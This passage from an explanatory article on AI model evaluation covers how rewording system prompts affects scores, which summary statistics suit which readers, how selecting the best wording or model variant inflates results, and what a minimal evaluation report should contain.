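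The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make reliability a separate objective alongside capability. They propose that evaluators run each task several times, rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning, and report how much performance changes. In more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models, they found that agents often coped well with technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could still fail when someone reworded a request. Reliability had also improved much less than accuracy among models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the tests covered few benchmarks. The findings support testing several wordings, but because the agents were carrying out set tasks, they don't indicate how large the effect would be for requests the operator did not foresee.

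The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that evaluators record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results. It also recommends that they report uncertainty and keep the full logs and prompt templates. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first such document.

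Evaluators have to adapt this advice when they test how models handle requests the system prompt does not cover. These tests measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, but the NIST draft focuses on what models can do, and the network excludes evaluations of likely behavior.

### Which summary suits which reader?

An evaluator can summarize scores from several wordings in more than one way. The invented figures below show the long-run pass rates of three models under ten equivalent wordings of the cookware prompt, with no sampling noise.

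| Model | Average | Best wording | Worst wording | Score reached under nine of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 82 | 56 | 77 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 74 | 88 | 68 | 69 |

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score across wordings for developers presenting a new model, because it measures how well the model handles paraphrases in general. A ranks first on that measure. For someone building a particular application around one fixed prompt, they recommend the score with the best wording, which ranks C first. In their own data, the top three models under the benchmark's original instructions were, on most tasks, not the same as the top three by average or best wording.

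They also propose a combined score for platforms that offer many applications. It multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the average:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

For A this is 0.82 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.78, slightly more than the 0.76 that B and C both get. But the formula doesn't account separately for the worst wording, so A scores highest even though it passes only 56% of requests under its worst prompt.

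An operator who can't test a prompt before using it needs to know about that 56%. If one failure of this kind would be unacceptable, B is the safest choice. If the operator can accept a one-in-ten risk, the last column is more useful, and A does better there. The international guidance similarly suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

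Worst-case scores need careful interpretation because they depend on noise and on how many wordings were tested. Suppose a model's true score is 76 under all ten wordings, but each measured score has a standard error of four points. The lowest of the ten measured scores would average about 70, even though the model isn't sensitive to wording. A low quantile, such as the score that 90% of wordings reach, depends less on a single result, but estimating it well takes more than ten wordings.

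The best-wording score is less useful for uncovered requests than for most tasks. The cookware shop can tune its prompt on questions about pans, but the wording that works best for those may not work best for wine. If the shop discovers the wine question during testing, it can add a rule about wine, and the request is no longer uncovered. The score is therefore relevant mainly to operators who test a varied set of unforeseen requests and want a prompt that also helps with similar requests they haven't tested.

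### What if nobody would use some of the wordings?

An average over many wordings may include some that no operator would write, such as "Use no word count except eight" from the study by Zhan and colleagues. A model that handles ordinary instructions well shouldn't rank lower because it handles strange ones badly. The international guidance supports this objection, since it recommends approximating the conditions of real use and avoiding contrived scenarios.

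The objection is a good reason to choose wordings carefully, but not a reason to use only one. An evaluator's standard template may be just as unlike the prompts real operators write. It is better to have several people write prompts from the same description of a business, or to adapt prompts from working products. If some styles are much more common than others, the evaluator can give them more weight in the average. Strange but valid wordings still belong in a stress test, with their results reported separately.

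### How choosing the best wording inflates a score

Suppose an operator tests one model with ten wordings of its system prompt. The model's true pass rate averages 75% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of three points. Because the operator uses a limited number of requests, each measured score also has random error with a standard deviation of four points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or five points.

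With the multiplier of 1.54 given earlier for the best of ten, the winning wording should score about 75 + 1.54 × 5 = 82.7. Only 3²/5², or 36%, of that 7.7-point advantage is real, so the wording's true pass rate would be about 77.8. The operator would gain almost three points by choosing it but would report a gain of almost eight.

Testing the best-scoring wording on new requests removes the part of its gain that came only from fitting the requests used to choose it. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this test, and the International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

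Other operators would get about 75% with a typical wording, so the score doesn't represent their results even when it is measured on new requests. Tuning every model's prompt still favors the models most sensitive to wording, because they gain the most. If the true standard deviation between wordings were six points instead of three, the best of ten wordings would score about 11 points above the average.

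The highest-scoring wording may also change when the operator tests different questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. With 200 mathematics questions per sample, the prompt rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average rank correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts came first across the five samples. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a different prompt came first in each sample.

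Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound, which is its average score minus its standard error across samples. This penalizes prompts whose scores vary widely. On held-out samples, the method did better than choosing the highest average in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight. The prompts also differed in how much reasoning they asked for and what form the answer should take, so wording alone doesn't explain all the differences in their scores.

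### Limiting the choice

Model developers can exploit noise too, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing cites a report that one developer privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. He used 4,676 of the site's matches to estimate how much this strategy could raise a model's Elo rating. A 56-point lead in Elo means winning about 58% of matches.

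| Who or what judges the matches | Expected gain from the best of 27 variants |
|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points |
| One grader model, one grading prompt | 56 points |
| One grader model, five grading prompts | 46 points |
| Three grader models, one grading prompt | 46 points |
| Three grader models, five grading prompts | 32 points |

The fall from 56 to 32 is a reduction of about 43%. Averaging over grading prompts alone gives a reduction of only 18%, so most of the benefit requires several graders as well. Messing varied the instructions to the graders rather than an operator's system prompt, so the 43% isn't an estimate of the gain from rewording system prompts. Even so, averaging a score over more of the choices that produce it leaves less noise to exploit.

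Evaluators can avoid picking favourable wordings by choosing the wordings, the summary statistic and the rule for excluding faulty prompts before running any model. Researchers call this preregistration, and the international guidance describes it as best practice. Evaluators who later find a mistake in a wording can still correct it, but should publish the results with and without the correction.

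Even if an evaluator fixes the wordings in advance, a developer can train a model on them once they are public. Keeping them private prevents this. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an official precedent, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on datasets that the developers can't see. But outsiders can't check whether private wordings are equivalent, and an evaluator could still choose among them unless they were fixed in advance.

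A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to publish a random half of the wordings, keep the other half private until they stop using it, and report scores for both. A model that scores much higher on the public half may have seen those prompts in training. Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private half, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the text.

### A minimum report

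A reader needs six things to judge how far wording affects a result:

1. The full text of the system prompts, requests and grading instructions, with a release date for anything still private.
2. How the evaluator produced the wordings and checked that they were equivalent, including how many failed the check.
3. Every model's score under every wording, including the results the evaluator considers odd.
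4. The target of inference, such as these exact prompts or all operators of a certain kind.
5. Intervals that include the effects of wording and format, with a list of the other sources of variation they cover.
6. The share of wordings under which each claimed ranking holds.

The last item needs some planning because each wording belongs to one deployment. The simplest solution is to group the wordings into sets, each containing one version of every system prompt. The invented scores below come from four such sets, each with its own layout.

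| Model | Paragraphs | Bullets | Headings | XML tags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| B | 68 | 74 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| C | 71 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 69 |

A results paragraph for this evaluation, also with invented details, might read:

> The evaluation covered 40 retail, teaching and banking assistants, each tested with 25 requests that its system prompt didn't cover. Two writers prepared four equivalent wordings of every system prompt, one in each of four layouts, and finalized them before testing any model. Independent readers rejected 11 of the first 160 wordings, which the writers replaced. The results are meant to apply to operators of these kinds who write their own prompts. Model A handled 78% of requests acceptably, model B 71% and model C 69%. A led B by 7 points (95% interval 1 to 13) and ranked first with all four sets of prompts. B led C by 2 points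 (−4 to 8) but trailed with one set, so the evaluation doesn't establish which of them is better. The intervals account for variation in deployments, requests, wordings, layouts and responses. The appendix contains all the scores and prompts, including the rejected wordings.

The intervals combine the variation between the four sets with the invented deployment and request variances from the earlier worked example. They extend about 2.3 standard errors on either side instead of two, because four sets give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary between sets. For the same reason, A's first place with all four sets is weaker evidence than it looks, and A could still lose its lead with a fifth layout.

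### What a small team can afford

If every model answers every request under all four wordings, the evaluation needs 4,000 responses per model. A team that can collect only 1,000 could divide the requests among the four sets. With the variances from the earlier example, this would raise the standard error of A's lead only from 2.7 to 3.0 points. Collecting 1,000 responses with one wording per deployment and a single shared layout would give a standard error of 4.6 points. Dividing the requests would make the scores for each set noisier, so the team would have to be more cautious about the share of sets under which a ranking holds.

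The main extra requirement is then people's time. Four wordings for each of 40 deployments means 120 additional prompts, which would take 20 hours if each took ten minutes to write and check. A script can produce different layouts of the same text much faster, though someone still has to check that an added heading hasn't made a list of tasks look complete. If the team doesn't also have the resources for a large group of readers to check that the wordings are equivalent, it can have a few readers check the prompts most likely to cause problems, and state in the report how limited the check was.

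A small pilot can show where to add data. In one of Messing's tests, the recommendations from a pilot broadly matched those from a full run eight times as large. The International Network leaves open which practices a team with few resources should put first. Publishing the prompts and stating the target of inference are sensible first steps, since both require almost no resources. A team with only one wording per deployment can do both, limit its claims to those prompts as written, and let others test the same models with new wordings.
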